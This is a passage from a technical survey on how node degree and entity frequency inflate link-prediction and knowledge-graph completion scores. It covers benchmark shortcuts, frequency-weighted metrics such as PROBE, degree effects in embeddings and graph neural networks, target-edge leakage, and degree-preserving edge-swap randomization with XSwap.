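Scores also tend to be higher when a relation has few plausible tails. Only 91 diseases appear as tails of the drug–disease relations in Hetionet, a biomedical graph. A model that ranked these 91 in random order above everything else would have a hits@10 of 0.11 and a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.06, well above guessing among all 47,000 or so entities. It could do this using only the kind of entity the relation needs, without any information about the particular drug.

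### Benchmarks with a default answer

One relation in FB15k-237 gives the currency of a film's budget. The answer is the US dollar in 146 of its 151 test triples, so always answering "dollar" gives a hits@1 of 0.97. Rossi, Firmani and Merialdo (2021), in *Knowledge Graph Embeddings or Bias Graph Embeddings*, found that the models they tested ranked the right answer first whenever it was the dollar and never when it was another currency, as a model that ignored the film would.

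Rossi and colleagues then searched five benchmarks for test predictions that a model could get right in a similar way. For tail queries, they flagged a prediction in any of these cases, with matching definitions for head queries:

- Dominant answer: the right tail appears in more than 75 percent of the relation's training triples.
- Default answer: heads can have several tails, and more than half of the heads in the relation have this one among them. English could be such an answer for languages spoken.
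- Overlapping relation: another relation already joins the same head and tail in the training data, and more than half of the pairs it joins also have the relation in question.

Dominant and default answers depend on how often an answer occurs, while overlapping relations depend on a particular edge between the two entities. In FB15k-237, 4.4 percent of predictions had a dominant answer, 5.5 percent had a default answer and none had an overlapping relation. Rossi and colleagues flagged 9.8 percent of predictions in total.

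They removed the flagged predictions from the test and recalculated the scores of eight embedding models and the rule learner AnyBURL without retraining them. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

| System | hits@1, all predictions | hits@1, flagged ones removed | Share of first-place answers that came from flagged predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComplEx | 0.272 | 0.205 | 32% |
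| AnyBURL | 0.269 | 0.201 | 33% |
| InteractE | 0.263 | 0.197 | 32% |
| TuckER | 0.259 | 0.191 | 33% |
| HAKE | 0.249 | 0.189 | 32% |
| TransE | 0.217 | 0.153 | 36% |
| CrossE | 0.212 | 0.145 | 38% |
| RSN | 0.198 | 0.130 | 41% |
| CapsE | 0.073 | 0.028 | 65% |

The flagged tenth of the predictions supplied about a third of the correct first-place answers for most systems. ComplEx, for example, was right on about 89 percent of the flagged predictions and 20.5 percent of the others. The rule learner gained as much as the embedding models, which is consistent with its use of rules that have no conditions.

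On this benchmark, frequent answers raised the scores of all nine systems but did not change their order.

Removing easy questions lowers any model's score, so the drop alone does not show that a system used frequency. The results on film currencies are stronger evidence because the models also failed whenever the usual answer was wrong. Rossi and colleagues add that many of the remaining test facts may be impossible to infer from the training data, even for a person. If so, a test without default answers would be fairer but might contain few facts that a model could predict.

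### Inverse and overlapping relations

Knowledge-graph benchmarks have another shortcut, which does not depend on degree. If the training data contains a triple linking a film to its director, a model can reverse that triple to answer a test question about which film the person directed. FB15k and WN18 contained many such pairs of training and test triples. Researchers later removed inverse relations from these datasets to create FB15k-237 and WN18RR.

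This shortcut is structural, though trivial, because it relies on a recorded edge between the two entities in the query. A fixed ordering of entities cannot exploit it. Swapping edges within a relation would also destroy most of these matches while leaving every entity's per-relation degree unchanged.

The WordNet benchmarks show that inverse and symmetric relations can raise scores separately from the bias toward frequent entities. Rossi and colleagues flagged none of the predictions in WN18 or WN18RR under their three definitions of bias. Yet when they removed the predictions that involved inverse or symmetric relations, the hits@1 of ComplEx fell from 0.944 to 0.215 on WN18 and from 0.443 to 0.161 on WN18RR, which still has symmetric relations.

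Overlapping relations raise scores in a similar way. In YAGO3-10, two very common relations, *affiliated to* and *plays for*, are almost interchangeable. Removing predictions with an overlapping relation lowered the hits@1 of ComplEx from 0.501 to 0.232, while removing those with a dominant answer lowered it only to 0.487. The large drop is therefore mostly evidence of duplicated facts and provides little evidence about frequent entities.

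### Hub genes in a biomedical graph

Researchers use biomedical knowledge graphs to choose which genes to study as possible causes of a disease or targets for a drug, so a model's preference for hubs can affect those choices as well as test scores. *Implications of Topological Imbalance for Representation Learning on Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (Bonner, Kirik and colleagues, 2021) examines this preference in Hetionet, which has 2.2 million edges between genes, diseases, drugs and other entities.

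TransE adds the relation's vector to the head's vector and gives a tail a higher score the closer its own vector is to the sum. For each of the 137 diseases, the trained model scored every gene as a possible associated gene, and the scores correlated strongly with the genes' total degrees. For diseases with few recorded genes, the model ranked many hub genes with no known link to the disease above genes whose link was in the training data.

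Test accuracy was much higher when the correct gene had a high degree. Over ten random splits, hits@10 was 0.118 when the correct gene's degree was above 1,000 and 0.012 when it was below 200. The mean rank was 301 for the high-degree genes and 4,354 for the low-degree ones.

Well-studied genes might have high scores because they are involved in more diseases, so Bonner and colleagues also changed the graph and retrained the model. They chose the gene TRG, which had a single edge and the lowest rank for both breast cancer and a rare eye disease, and gave it random edges that were of valid types but had no biological meaning. With enough of these edges, TRG became one of the highest-ranked genes for both diseases. This is direct evidence that degree can raise a gene's score without any relevant information.

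Another gene, UBC, had nearly 10,000 edges, mostly to other genes, and only one to a disease. TransE still ranked it among the top 100 genes for every disease, and between 23rd and 82nd for five diseases that the study examined closely. In OpenBioLink, another biomedical graph, UBC has 5,937 edges and many genes have similar degrees. There, it ranked between 232nd and 3,329th for the same five diseases.

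UBC's high rank, despite its tail-relation degree of only 1 here, is compatible with the finding of Shomer and colleagues that tail-relation degree matters most, because the two studies measured different things. Shomer and colleagues measured how accurately models predict, while Bonner and colleagues measured which genes a model ranks highly, whether or not they are correct. Favoring tails that are common in the relation raises a model's test score. TransE appears to have learned a cruder tendency to favor entities that are common anywhere in the graph. The two tendencies overlap because highly connected genes also tend to have more disease edges. Placing UBC near the top of every list adds almost nothing to the test score and pushes other genes down.

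The correlation between degree and score also appeared with four other embedding models and in other tasks, such as predicting which genes a drug binds to. It was weakest for ComplEx, which also had the lowest accuracy.

*Elucidating the semantics-topology trade-off* (2024) tested how much the embedding model RotatE depends on relation labels by corrupting them in Hetionet and in GNBR, a graph extracted from text. Performance fell by 23 percent in Hetionet but only 2 percent in GNBR. After the researchers thinned out the highly connected triples, the same corruption reduced it by 60 percent in Hetionet and 22 percent in GNBR. Thinning out low-degree or random triples did not have this effect. When hubs dominate a graph, a model can apparently perform fairly well with little information about what the relations mean.

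### Popularity-stratified metrics

One response is to keep the test set but give less weight to frequent entities. Mohamed and colleagues proposed stratified versions of hits@k and mean reciprocal rank for this purpose. Let N(x) be the number of recorded triples that contain an entity or relation x. Its weight is

w(x) = 1 / N(x)^β,

with separate exponents β_e for entities and β_r for relations. For one test triple,

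strat-hits@k(h, r, t) = [w(t)·T + w(h)·H] / [w(t) + w(h)],

where T is 1 if the model ranks the right tail in the top k and 0 otherwise, and H is the same for the head. The stratified reciprocal rank replaces T and H with the two reciprocal ranks. The metric then averages the triples of each relation and combines the relations' averages M(r) into

strat-metric = Σ w(r)·M(r) / Σ w(r).

With β_e = 0 and β_r = −1, each relation counts in proportion to its frequency, which gives the ordinary metric. With both exponents at 0, every relation counts equally. Positive values give more weight to rare entities and relations.

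Mohamed and colleagues called the most frequent 10 percent of entities and relations popular. By this definition, about 81 percent of the triples in FB15k mixed popular and unpopular elements. Because few triples are popular as a whole, the researchers weighted entities and relations separately.

However, the formula divides the entity weights by their sum within each triple, so they only shift weight between the triple's head query and its tail query. A triple with two very frequent entities still counts as much as any other triple in its relation. Suppose the most common tail in the birth-country example appears in 400 triples and each head in 10. With β_e = 1, the tail query gets only 2.4 percent of the triple's weight, so the fixed order gains almost nothing from it. But if the heads also appear in 400 triples each, both queries get half of the weight, as in the ordinary metric.

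Mohamed and colleagues tested TransE, DistMult, HolE and ComplEx on FB15k and YAGO3-10. All four scored lower as β_e rose from −1 to 1, meaning they predicted the more frequent end of a triple better than the rarer end. This may be partly because there are more right answers when the rarer end is the one being predicted. For example, a great many people were born in the United States, but each of them has only one birthplace.

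Changing β_r affected the models differently. On FB15k, ComplEx improved as the weight moved to rarer relations, while the other three got worse. On YAGO3-10, scores first fell and then rose. Mohamed and colleagues suspect this is because the dataset has only 37 relations.

They describe their metrics as unbiased estimates of the true hits@k and reciprocal rank, but whether the estimates are unbiased depends on how facts go missing. They assume that the share of an entity's true facts that the graph records is proportional to a power α of its true frequency. The recorded share is then proportional to N(x)^β with β = α/(α + 1), and dividing by it corrects for the missing facts. A power-law distribution of frequencies does not by itself imply that this assumption holds. If an entity is frequent simply because more facts about it are true, the weights favor rare entities without correcting any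 recording error.

### PROBE

Moon and Ko proposed a framework called PROBE after comparing the embedding model RotatE with RNNLogic, which learns logical rules. RotatE was more accurate in every popularity group except the highest, yet RNNLogic had the better overall score.

PROBE first converts the rank of each right answer into a score:

f(rank) = (rank^−α − n^−α) / (1 − n^−α),

where n is the number of candidates. The score is 1 for first place and 0 for last place. The exponent α sets how steeply it falls in between, and with α = 1 it is nearly the reciprocal rank. PROBE then takes a weighted average over all queries, with the weight

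w = 1 / (ε + N)^β,

where N is the number of training triples that contain the right answer and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Unlike the stratified metrics, this gives less weight to every query with a frequent answer, even when the other entity is frequent too.

N counts triples of all relations. As a result, UBC would get a very low weight on a disease query, although it is a rare answer to such queries. Moon, Kang and Ko (2026), in *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion*, extended the framework to take the relation into account. They multiply two weights, each with the same exponent β. One depends on how common the entity is in the graph, and the other on the share of the entity's triples that have the relation in question. If ε is negligible, the entity's total degree cancels out:

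[d(e) / 2E] · [d(e, r) / d(e)] = d(e, r) / 2E.

Here E is the number of triples, d(e) is the entity's total degree, and d(e, r) is its number of triples with relation r. The new weight is therefore inversely proportional to a power of the per-relation degree, although that degree counts both directions together.

In the birth-country example, suppose 30 other tails share the remaining 30 percent of triples equally. With β = 1 and weights based on per-relation degree, each of the 33 tails has the same total weight, and the hits@1 of the fixed order falls from 0.40 to 0.03. With β = 0.8, the highest value in the experiments, hits@1 falls to 0.06.

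PROBE can change which model looks best. On FB15k-237, TuckER leads with β = 0, but pLogicNet, another model based on logical rules, leads with β = 0.8 in both versions. On WN18RR, the two versions disagree. These are the scores there with α = 1:

| Model | First version, β = 0 | First version, β = 0.8 | Extended version, β = 0 | Extended version, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pLogicNet | 0.474 | 0.354 | 0.496 | 0.135 |
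| RNNLogic | 0.482 | 0.368 | 0.481 | 0.082 |
| TuckER | 0.469 | 0.367 | 0.463 | 0.079 |
| RotatE | 0.464 | 0.375 | 0.464 | 0.120 |

In the first version, pLogicNet drops from second place to last as β rises, which Moon and Ko take as a sign that it relies on popular entities. In the extended version, it ranks first at both values of β. The weights only partly explain this difference, since its score with β = 0 also changes between versions. Even so, whether a model seems to depend on frequent entities can change with the definition of frequency. Learning rules does not guarantee robustness, since RNNLogic falls from second to fifth of the six models in the extended comparison.

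High values of β also make the result depend on a few rare answers. With β = 0.8, a query whose answer has degree 1 counts about 250 times as much as one whose answer has degree 1,000. If the training data never pairs the answer with the relation, ε largely determines how much the query counts.

Both PROBE and the stratified metrics weight a prediction by the frequency of the entities involved, regardless of how the model made it. If a composition rule correctly infers from someone's country that the person speaks English, that prediction gets the same low weight as a default answer of "English".

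## How embeddings and graph neural networks encode degree

Link-prediction scores can rise with node degree even though most models never receive degree as an input. Node embeddings usually start as random vectors, and graph neural networks start from node features. But a node's edges determine how often it appears in the training data and how many neighbors contribute to its vector.

### Random-walk sampling

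DeepWalk learns from random walks, which visit nodes in proportion to their degrees. Suppose a walk in a graph with E edges is at each node x with probability k(x)/(2E), where k(x) is the degree of x. It leaves along each of x's edges with probability 1/k(x), so it crosses every edge in each direction with probability 1/(2E). Node y has k(y) edges, so the walk arrives there with probability k(y)/(2E), the same as before. In a connected graph, this is the share of time a long walk spends at y.

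DeepWalk starts the same number of walks at every node, so only the first positions are spread evenly across nodes. In the earlier example with 200 nodes, hubs fill 10 percent of the first positions but about 53 percent of the positions once the walks have spread out. *Networked Inequality* (Subramonian, Sagun and Sun, 2023) bounds how quickly this happens. In a single connected graph, the probability that a walk from x is at y after L steps differs from k(y)/2E by at most √(k(y)/k(x))·λ^L, where λ depends on the graph and is small when there are no bottlenecks between its parts.

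### The negative-sampling term

Hubs therefore appear in more training pairs, but whether they also get higher scores depends on what the training compares those pairs with. In the common negative-sampling version, each node has two vectors, u for its role as the center of a pair and v for its role as a nearby node. Training raises u(x)·v(y) when y occurs near x in a walk, and lowers u(x)·v(z) for b "noise" nodes z drawn at random. If the vectors have enough dimensions to fit every pair separately, the loss is lowest when

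u(x)·v(y) = log P(y|x) − log q(y) − log b,

where P(y|x) is the share of positions near x that y fills, and q(y) is the probability of drawing y as noise.

For nodes many steps apart, P(y|x) is close to k(y)/2E. What remains of degree then depends on q:

- With uniform noise, the score contains the full log k(y). A node with 100 times the degree of another scores 4.6 higher.
- With noise proportional to the number of visits, degree cancels out.
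- With noise proportional to the number of visits raised to the power 3/4, a convention from word embeddings, a quarter of log k(y) remains. The same difference in degree is then worth 1.15.

The correction can go too far at short range. If the training pairs only nodes that are one step apart, P(y|x) is 1/k(x) for every neighbor y, regardless of y's degree. Noise proportional to visits then gives hubs lower scores than other neighbors. The choice of noise can therefore add or remove the effect of degree. The embedding method residual2vec uses this choice to reduce degree bias.

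### Vector length as popularity

A dot product depends on the lengths of the two vectors as well as the angle between them:

u(x)·u(y) = |u(x)|·|u(y)|·cos θ.

Suppose a model scores links by dot product and the query node's vector has length 1. A hub whose vector has length 3 and a cosine of 0.4 with the query scores 1.2, while a low-degree node whose vector has length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 scores only 0.9. The hub ranks higher even though its direction matches the query less well.

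A vector's length raises its dot product with another vector only when their cosine is positive, so length acts as a general popularity term only if most vectors share a common direction. If all vectors point the same way and node x's vector has length √k(x), the dot product is √(k(x)·k(y)), which ranks pairs exactly as the preferential attachment score does. Dividing each vector by its length removes this term, but the directions may still encode degree if one coordinate grows with degree more than the others.

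A model trained on real edges and uniform negatives can lower its loss by learning such a popularity term. With one negative per positive, the best score for a pair is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among positives to its frequency among negatives. For a model that knows only the degrees, this ratio is k(x)·k(y)/⟨k⟩², as derived earlier, so degree is as useful in training as in the test.

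### Sum, mean and symmetric-normalized aggregation

In a graph neural network, the amount of degree information in a node's vector depends on how each layer combines the neighbors' vectors. Three common choices are:

- Sum: add up the neighbors' vectors.
- Mean: add them up and divide by the node's degree.
- Symmetric-normalized: divide each neighbor's vector by √(k(x)·k(y)), where x is the node and y the neighbor, and add up the results. The standard graph convolutional network (GCN) does this.

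Suppose every node has the same input feature, the number 1. A hub has 100 neighbors, a leaf has one, and all these neighbors have degree 4. The table shows the results after one layer without trained weights, and the dot-product scores for pairs of such nodes. Many implementations also count each node as its own neighbor, but this example does not.

| Aggregation | Hub | Leaf | Score of two hubs | Score of hub and leaf | Score of two leaves |
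|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100 | 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| Symmetric-normalized | 5 | 0.5 | 25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Sum aggregation keeps the whole degree, so the dot product of two nodes' values is their preferential attachment score. Symmetric normalization keeps the square root of the degree, which gives the same ranking with smaller differences. Its values also depend on the neighbors' degrees. If the leaf's only neighbor had degree 100 instead of 4, the leaf's value would be 0.1 instead of 0.5.

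Mean aggregation loses all information about degree here, and adding layers would not recover it. With real features, the spread of the averages still reflects degree to some extent. If the neighbors' features are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the average has a standard deviation of 0.1 for the hub and 1 for the leaf. Hub vectors therefore lie close to the overall average, while leaf vectors are more scattered.

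### The preferential attachment theorem

Subramonian, Sagun and Sun extended the symmetric-normalized case to networks with several layers and arbitrary features. They considered a GCN that scores pairs by dot product, in a graph whose nodes fall into groups such as academic fields. Their theorem states that, for two nodes in the same group, the expected score is approximately

C·√(k(x)·k(y)),

where C is a constant for the group and k counts only edges within the group. The proof has four steps.

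1. Approximate the network by a linear function of its input features. This requires two assumptions: each path along which a feature travels to a node is active independently, with the same probability for both nodes of the pair, and the approximation errors average to zero.
2. Write each node's expected vector as a weighted sum of transformed features. The weights are entries of P^L, where L is the number of layers and P is the matrix with entries 1/√(k(x)·k(y)) for joined nodes and 0 otherwise.
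3. Assume that groups have few edges between them and that random walks spread quickly within each one. The entry of P^L for nodes x and y is then close to √(k(x)·k(y)) divided by the sum of the group's degrees.
4. Each expected vector is then √k(x) times a vector that is the same for the whole group. Taking the dot product of two such vectors gives the result.

If this approximation were exact, the vectors in a group would differ only in length. The scores could not reflect which neighbors two nodes share, so the model could not use a structural rule within the group.

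The theorem also bounds the error, but the bound is too loose to guarantee much on real graphs. It depends on ζ, which is λ^L plus a term for edges between groups. For a single group of n nodes with equal degrees and equal transformed features, the first part of the bound is 2nζ times the predicted score. With 10,000 nodes and two layers, this part is smaller than the score only if λ is below about 0.007, and λ is much larger on sparse graphs. The support for the formula therefore comes mainly from experiments.

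Subramonian and colleagues trained GCNs on ten citation, co-authorship and social networks, and compared the formula's predictions with the GCNs' scores for test pairs within the same group. With four-layer GCNs, the correlation was between 0.75 and 0.94 on nine of the networks. The paper reports 0.08 for the tenth, a co-authorship network of physicists, but this may be a misprint because the formula's error there was as small as on the others. The formula also fitted most two-layer GCNs well. When a small neural network replaced the dot product, the correlations fell to between 0.37 and 0.83.

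These correlations probably overstate how well degree alone predicts the scores. The researchers fitted a separate slope for each group, using the same scores they then compared with the formula, so differences between groups also contribute to the fit. The formula was less accurate for pairs with a low degree product, dissimilar features, or very high scores. It also never predicts negative scores, which the trained networks sometimes gave. In these cases, features seem to matter more than degree.

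For mean aggregation, a parallel theorem predicts the same score for every pair in a group. The trained models' scores varied but did not rise with degree. On three other graphs, tested with randomly sampled negatives, the symmetric-normalized GCN had a higher AUC than the mean version: 0.75 against 0.58 for basketball players on Twitter, 0.78 against 0.76 for citations and 0.91 against 0.88 for bank clients. The advantage may come partly from degree, since scoring pairs by degree raises AUC when negatives are sampled randomly, but the experiment did not test this.

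### Why low-degree nodes fare worse in node classification

A model can give hubs higher scores without being more accurate on them. The clearest evidence that accuracy differs by degree comes from node classification.

The more neighbors a node has, the more evidence they provide about its label. Suppose there are two classes and each neighbor independently belongs to the node's class with probability 0.7. Predicting the majority class among the neighbors is correct 70 percent of the time with one neighbor, 78 percent with three and 92 percent with eleven.

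Subramonian and colleagues reviewed 38 papers on node classification and found that 21 explained degree bias by saying that the neighborhoods of low-degree nodes contain too little information or too much noise. They also proved a version of this explanation, which uses the difference between a network's scores for the right class and a wrong one. Let R be the squared mean of this difference divided by its variance. If the right class scores higher on average, the probability that the network prefers the wrong one is at most 1/(1 + R).

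For a simplified network with mean aggregation, R has a lower bound that grows as random walks from the node reach a wider variety of nodes. With one layer, the bound for a node of degree k is proportional to 1/(1 + 1/k), which is 0.50 for degree 1, 0.91 for degree 10 and 0.99 for degree 100. Most of the benefit comes from the first few neighbors. The bound also improves if the neighbors belong to the node's own class and were in the training data, so degree is only one factor.

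Training may add to the gap. According to the survey *Graph Learning* (2025), Kang and colleagues traced the gap to the gradients that update a GCN's weights. Subramonian and colleagues found that symmetric-normalized networks can reduce their training error more slowly on low-degree nodes. But with enough training, the networks reached their maximum possible training accuracy, so slow learning alone cannot explain the errors on test nodes.

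### Why link prediction differs

An extra neighbor gives a node classifier more evidence for a single label, but in link prediction a node with more edges also has more hidden edges to find, and its neighbors may have little in common. Wang and Derr reported in 2022 that link prediction often works better for low-degree nodes than for high-degree ones.

Wang and other co-authors later compared nodes below and above degree cut-offs from 1 to 10. The low-degree group did better at every cut-off on both Collab and Citation2. The researchers explain this with "topological concentration", which measures how much a node's surroundings overlap with those of its neighbors. It is high for someone whose five contacts all know one another and low for a hub that joins many separate groups. Across their experiments, this measure correlated with performance 82 percent more strongly than degree did. The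 share of highly concentrated nodes rose as degree went from 1 to 4 and then gradually fell, which matches the rise and fall in accuracy on Citation2.

The choice of metric also affects the comparison. If a model ranks n candidates at random for a node with m hidden edges, its top K candidates include K·m/n of those edges on average. Its expected precision is therefore m/n, and its expected recall is K/n. With 10,000 candidates, expected precision is 0.005 for a node with 50 hidden edges and 0.0001 for a node with one, while expected recall is the same for both.

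Even for a perfect model, precision favors high-degree nodes, while recall at a small K can favor low-degree ones. With K = 10, a perfect model gets a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2 for a node with 50 hidden edges, but a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1 for a node with one hidden edge.

### Target edges left in the graph

Graph neural networks are often trained to predict edges that are still in the graph they use to pass information, which makes results worse for low-degree nodes. Each endpoint's vector already includes information from the other, so the network can learn to detect the edge instead of inferring it from the rest of the graph. This no longer works at test time, when the edges to be predicted are absent.

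In *Pitfalls in Link Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues argue that leaving target edges in the message-passing graph does the most damage at low-degree nodes. A node of degree 1 gets all its information from neighbors through the target edge, while a node of degree 50 has 49 other edges. They also prove that removing an edge changes another node's influence on a low-degree node more than on a high-degree one. The proof assumes an untrained network and random walks that never return to their starting point.

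Networks usually train on small batches of edges, and removing every target edge in a batch can break the graph into pieces and discard information needed to predict the other edges. The researchers' method, SpotTarget, therefore removes a target edge during training only if at least one of its endpoints has a degree below a threshold, set to 10 or 20 in the experiments. At test time it removes all test edges. The model in *Neural Common Neighbor with Completion for Link Prediction* (2023) instead removes all target edges during training.

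The following table shows the mean reciprocal rank on Citation2 for GraphSAGE, a widely used graph neural network.

| Target edges removed in training | All test edges | Lower endpoint degree is 2 | Lower endpoint degree is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Random selection | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| All | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| SpotTarget | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.51 |

The overall average barely changes, but the result for edges at degree-1 nodes nearly doubles, so the training procedure caused much of the weakness at these nodes. Removing every target edge gives most of the improvement, and SpotTarget does only slightly better.

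A large gap remains even with SpotTarget. This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding on the same network, but the two studies measured different things. Zhu and colleagues grouped test edges by the degrees of their endpoints and ranked each edge against sampled negatives. Wang and colleagues averaged results for each node and ranked it against all other nodes.

The effect was much larger on a sparse graph of Amazon search queries and products, where the average degree was 1.4. Removing target edges raised GraphSAGE's mean reciprocal rank from 0.04 to 0.66. Nearly every edge in this graph touches a low-degree node, so SpotTarget removed almost all the target edges. The result supports removing target edges, but it does not show that choosing them by degree is better than removing them all.

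By contrast, leaving test edges in the graph during testing inflates the results. On Collab, it raised hits@50 from 0.55 to 0.999 for SEAL, a network that examines the surroundings of each candidate pair.

### Two checks outside link prediction

Two studies from 2026 found that simple statistics based on degree also do well on other graph benchmarks.

PATTERN is a synthetic node-classification benchmark in which a model must identify the nodes of a small random graph, the pattern, planted in a larger host graph. In *PATTERN Can Be Solved from Memory*, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) averaged accuracy over the two classes, so giving every node the same label scores 50 percent. Logistic regression on a node's degree and the size of its graph scored 85.2 percent. Adding statistics about the nodes up to two steps away raised this to 86.6 percent, compared with 89.8 percent for the best published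 network. Degree is informative because pattern nodes connect to the whole host at a high rate, whereas host nodes connect at that rate only within their own part of the host.

The small difference between 85.2 and 89.8 does not show that the networks rely on degree. The benchmark uses the same 100 patterns in training and testing, and the highest-scoring networks depend on having seen them. When Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi retrained the two best networks and tested them on new patterns, the networks' scores fell from 90.4 to 81.9 and from 90.7 to 82.4. The regression with two-step statistics still scored 86.3, more than any of the five networks tested. Simple statistics are therefore enough to do well on new patterns, but this result does not show what the networks compute.

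The second study is about counting triangles, the simplest structural rule in link prediction. In *Do Sheaf Neural Networks Use Holonomy?*, Grover and Bourgerie (2026) generated graphs of 100 to 160 nodes with GraphUniverse, a tool for making synthetic benchmarks. They trained networks, which learn a rotation for each edge, to predict the number of triangles in a graph. As a check, they fitted a linear regression on seven numbers: the node count, the edge count, and the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation of the degrees.

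After training on only 30 graphs, the regression had a mean squared error of 0.053, on a scale where always predicting the average gives about 1. It beat the networks with learned rotations at every training size up to 3,000 graphs. This is plausible because degrees partly determine how many triangles to expect. In a large random graph with given degrees and no extreme hubs, the expected number is about

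(1/6)·[(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩]³,

where ⟨k²⟩ is the mean squared degree. The regression can use the mean and standard deviation of the degrees, which together determine this value.

Grover and Bourgerie also tested graphs in which all 100 nodes had degree 6, so that neither size nor degree could help. After training on 3,000 such graphs, the networks had an error of about 1.03, no better than predicting the average. They may have failed because they had relied on size and degree in the first experiment, or because they cannot count triangles in such regular graphs. Grover and Bourgerie caution that the regression's success shows only that these statistics predict the answer, not that the networks use them. The regression also received the node and edge counts, so its result does not isolate the contribution of degree.

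## Edge swaps: randomizing a graph while keeping every degree

Researchers isolate the effect of degree by comparing a real graph with random graphs in which every node keeps its degree. They usually make these graphs with edge swaps, each of which replaces edges a–b and c–d with a–d and c–b. Each of the four nodes loses one edge and gains another, so no degree changes. *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences* (Fosdick, Larremore and colleagues, 2016) traces the operation to a suggestion by Petersen in 1891.

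### The XSwap algorithm

Hanhijärvi, Garriga and Puolamäki (2009) presented a version called XSwap. For an undirected graph without self-loops (edges from a node to itself) or repeated edges, it works as follows.

1. Pick two edges at random, a–b and c–d.
2. Exchange their second nodes to get two candidate edges, a–d and c–b.
3. Check the candidates. The swap is invalid if either one is a self-loop or is already in the graph.
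4. If the swap is valid, replace the two old edges with the candidates. Otherwise, leave the graph as it is.
5. Repeat for a chosen number of attempts.

Take a graph with five nodes and the edges A–B, B–C, C–A and D–E. It consists of a triangle and a separate edge, so A, B and C have degree 2, while D and E have degree 1.

Suppose the first attempt picks A–B and D–E. The candidates are A–E and D–B. Neither is in the graph, so the swap is valid and the graph becomes the path E–A–C–B–D. All five degrees are the same as before, but the triangle is gone.

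Suppose the second attempt picks A–C and B–D. The swap would replace them with A–D and B–C, but the graph already contains B–C, so the algorithm rejects the swap and leaves the path unchanged.

An undirected edge has no first or second node, so the same two edges also allow another valid swap. Written as C–A and B–D, they become C–D and B–A. Fosdick and colleagues therefore choose between the two swaps at random. A program that always exchanged the second nodes in a stored list would also fix how often each node is listed first, a restriction unrelated to degree.

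### Self-loops and opposite-direction edges

In *The probability of edge existence due to node degree*, Zietz and colleagues added two options to XSwap so that it could handle more kinds of graph. One allows self-loops, and the other allows "antiparallel" edges, meaning that a→b and b→a can both be present.

In an undirected graph, the second option must be off, because a→b and b→a would be the same edge recorded twice. In a directed graph, both settings depend on what the edges mean. For example, self-loops make sense in a graph of citations between authors, who can cite themselves, but not in a graph of citations between papers.

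The settings can change the result completely. The open-source project hetio, which maintains the XSwap software, gives an example with two edges, 0→1 and 1→0. With both options on, the only possible swap produces 0→0 and 1→1, so each of the four possible edges is present in half of the randomized graphs. With self-loops off, no swap is valid, so the two original edges are always present.

A bipartite graph has two kinds of node, such as drugs and diseases, and every edge joins one kind to the other. If a program numbers each kind from 0, the edge (0, 0) joins drug 0 to disease 0 and is not a self-loop. Zietz and colleagues therefore turn both options on for bipartite graphs. But the software's introductory guide recommends turning self-loops off, which would wrongly forbid this pair and every other pair with matching numbers. If all nodes have different numbers, the self-loop setting makes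 no difference.

### A random walk over graphs

Repeated swaps form a random walk from graph to graph, with each swap as one step. In the example, the walk can reach seven graphs: the triangle with its separate edge, and six paths with D and E at the ends. These are all the graphs with this degree sequence and no self-loops or repeated edges. A fair null model should give each the same probability, 1/7.

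A graph with E edges has E(E − 1)/2 pairs of edges and two possible swaps for each pair, so each graph in the example has 12 possible swaps. Six of these swaps turn the triangle graph into a different graph, but only 4 do so for each path.

If rejected attempts also count as steps, the walk moves between any two neighboring graphs with probability 1/12 in either direction. It therefore spends an equal share of its time, 14.3 percent, at each of the seven graphs in the long run.

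If the program instead retries until a swap succeeds, without counting rejected attempts, the walk visits graphs with more valid swaps more often. The triangle graph then gets 6/(6 + 6·4), or 20 percent, and each path gets 13.3 percent. This would overstate how common triangles are by chance, so a real graph's triangles would look less remarkable. Coolen, De Martino and Annibale call the number of allowed moves from a graph its "mobility" and give an exact formula for it in *Constrained Markovian Dynamics of Random Graphs* (2009).

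Fosdick and colleagues note that incorrect algorithms tend not to account for this. One safeguard is to fix the number of attempts instead of the number of successful swaps, as the XSwap software does.

### Graphs that swaps cannot reach

Uniform sampling also requires that the walk can reach every graph with the given degrees. For undirected graphs without self-loops or repeated edges, mathematicians have proved several times that it can.

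Directed graphs are different because, if self-loops are not allowed, ordinary swaps cannot always reach every graph with the same in-degrees and out-degrees. For example, reversing the cycle a→b→c→a leaves every node with one incoming and one outgoing edge. But swaps cannot turn one cycle into the other, because any two edges of the cycle share a node, and exchanging their targets creates a self-loop.

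Adding a move that reverses such cycles solves the problem. NetworkX, a Python library for network analysis, provides a three-edge swap that turns a→b→c→d into a→c→b→d. When a and d are the same node, this reverses the cycle. Bipartite graphs don't need the extra move.

In undirected graphs that allow self-loops but not repeated edges, swaps also can't always reach every graph with the same degrees. For example, three nodes of degree 2 can form a triangle, or each can have a self-loop, which counts twice toward its degree. Every swap from either graph would create a repeated edge, so the walk cannot get from one to the other. According to Fosdick and colleagues, this affects few degree sequences. In *Switching edges to randomize networks*, Carstens and Horadam (2017) derived conditions for unbiased sampling in eight common classes of network.

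### How many swaps to make

The walk starts at the real graph, so it needs enough steps to make the result nearly independent of the starting point. This number of steps is called the mixing time. Mathematical bounds on it are far too large to be useful. Fosdick and colleagues cite one that is proportional to about k¹⁴·E¹⁰·log E, where k is the largest degree and E is the number of edges. For a graph with 10,000 edges and a largest degree of 10, that is about 10⁵⁵ swaps, ignoring the constant factor. They add that experiments generally suggest much shorter mixing times.

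In practice, people choose the number of swap attempts by rule of thumb. The XSwap software makes 10 attempts per edge by default, according to hetio's *Module xswap*. *Comparative analysis of graph randomization* (De Clerck, Van Utterbeeck and Rocha, 2024) cites a recommendation of 100 per edge.

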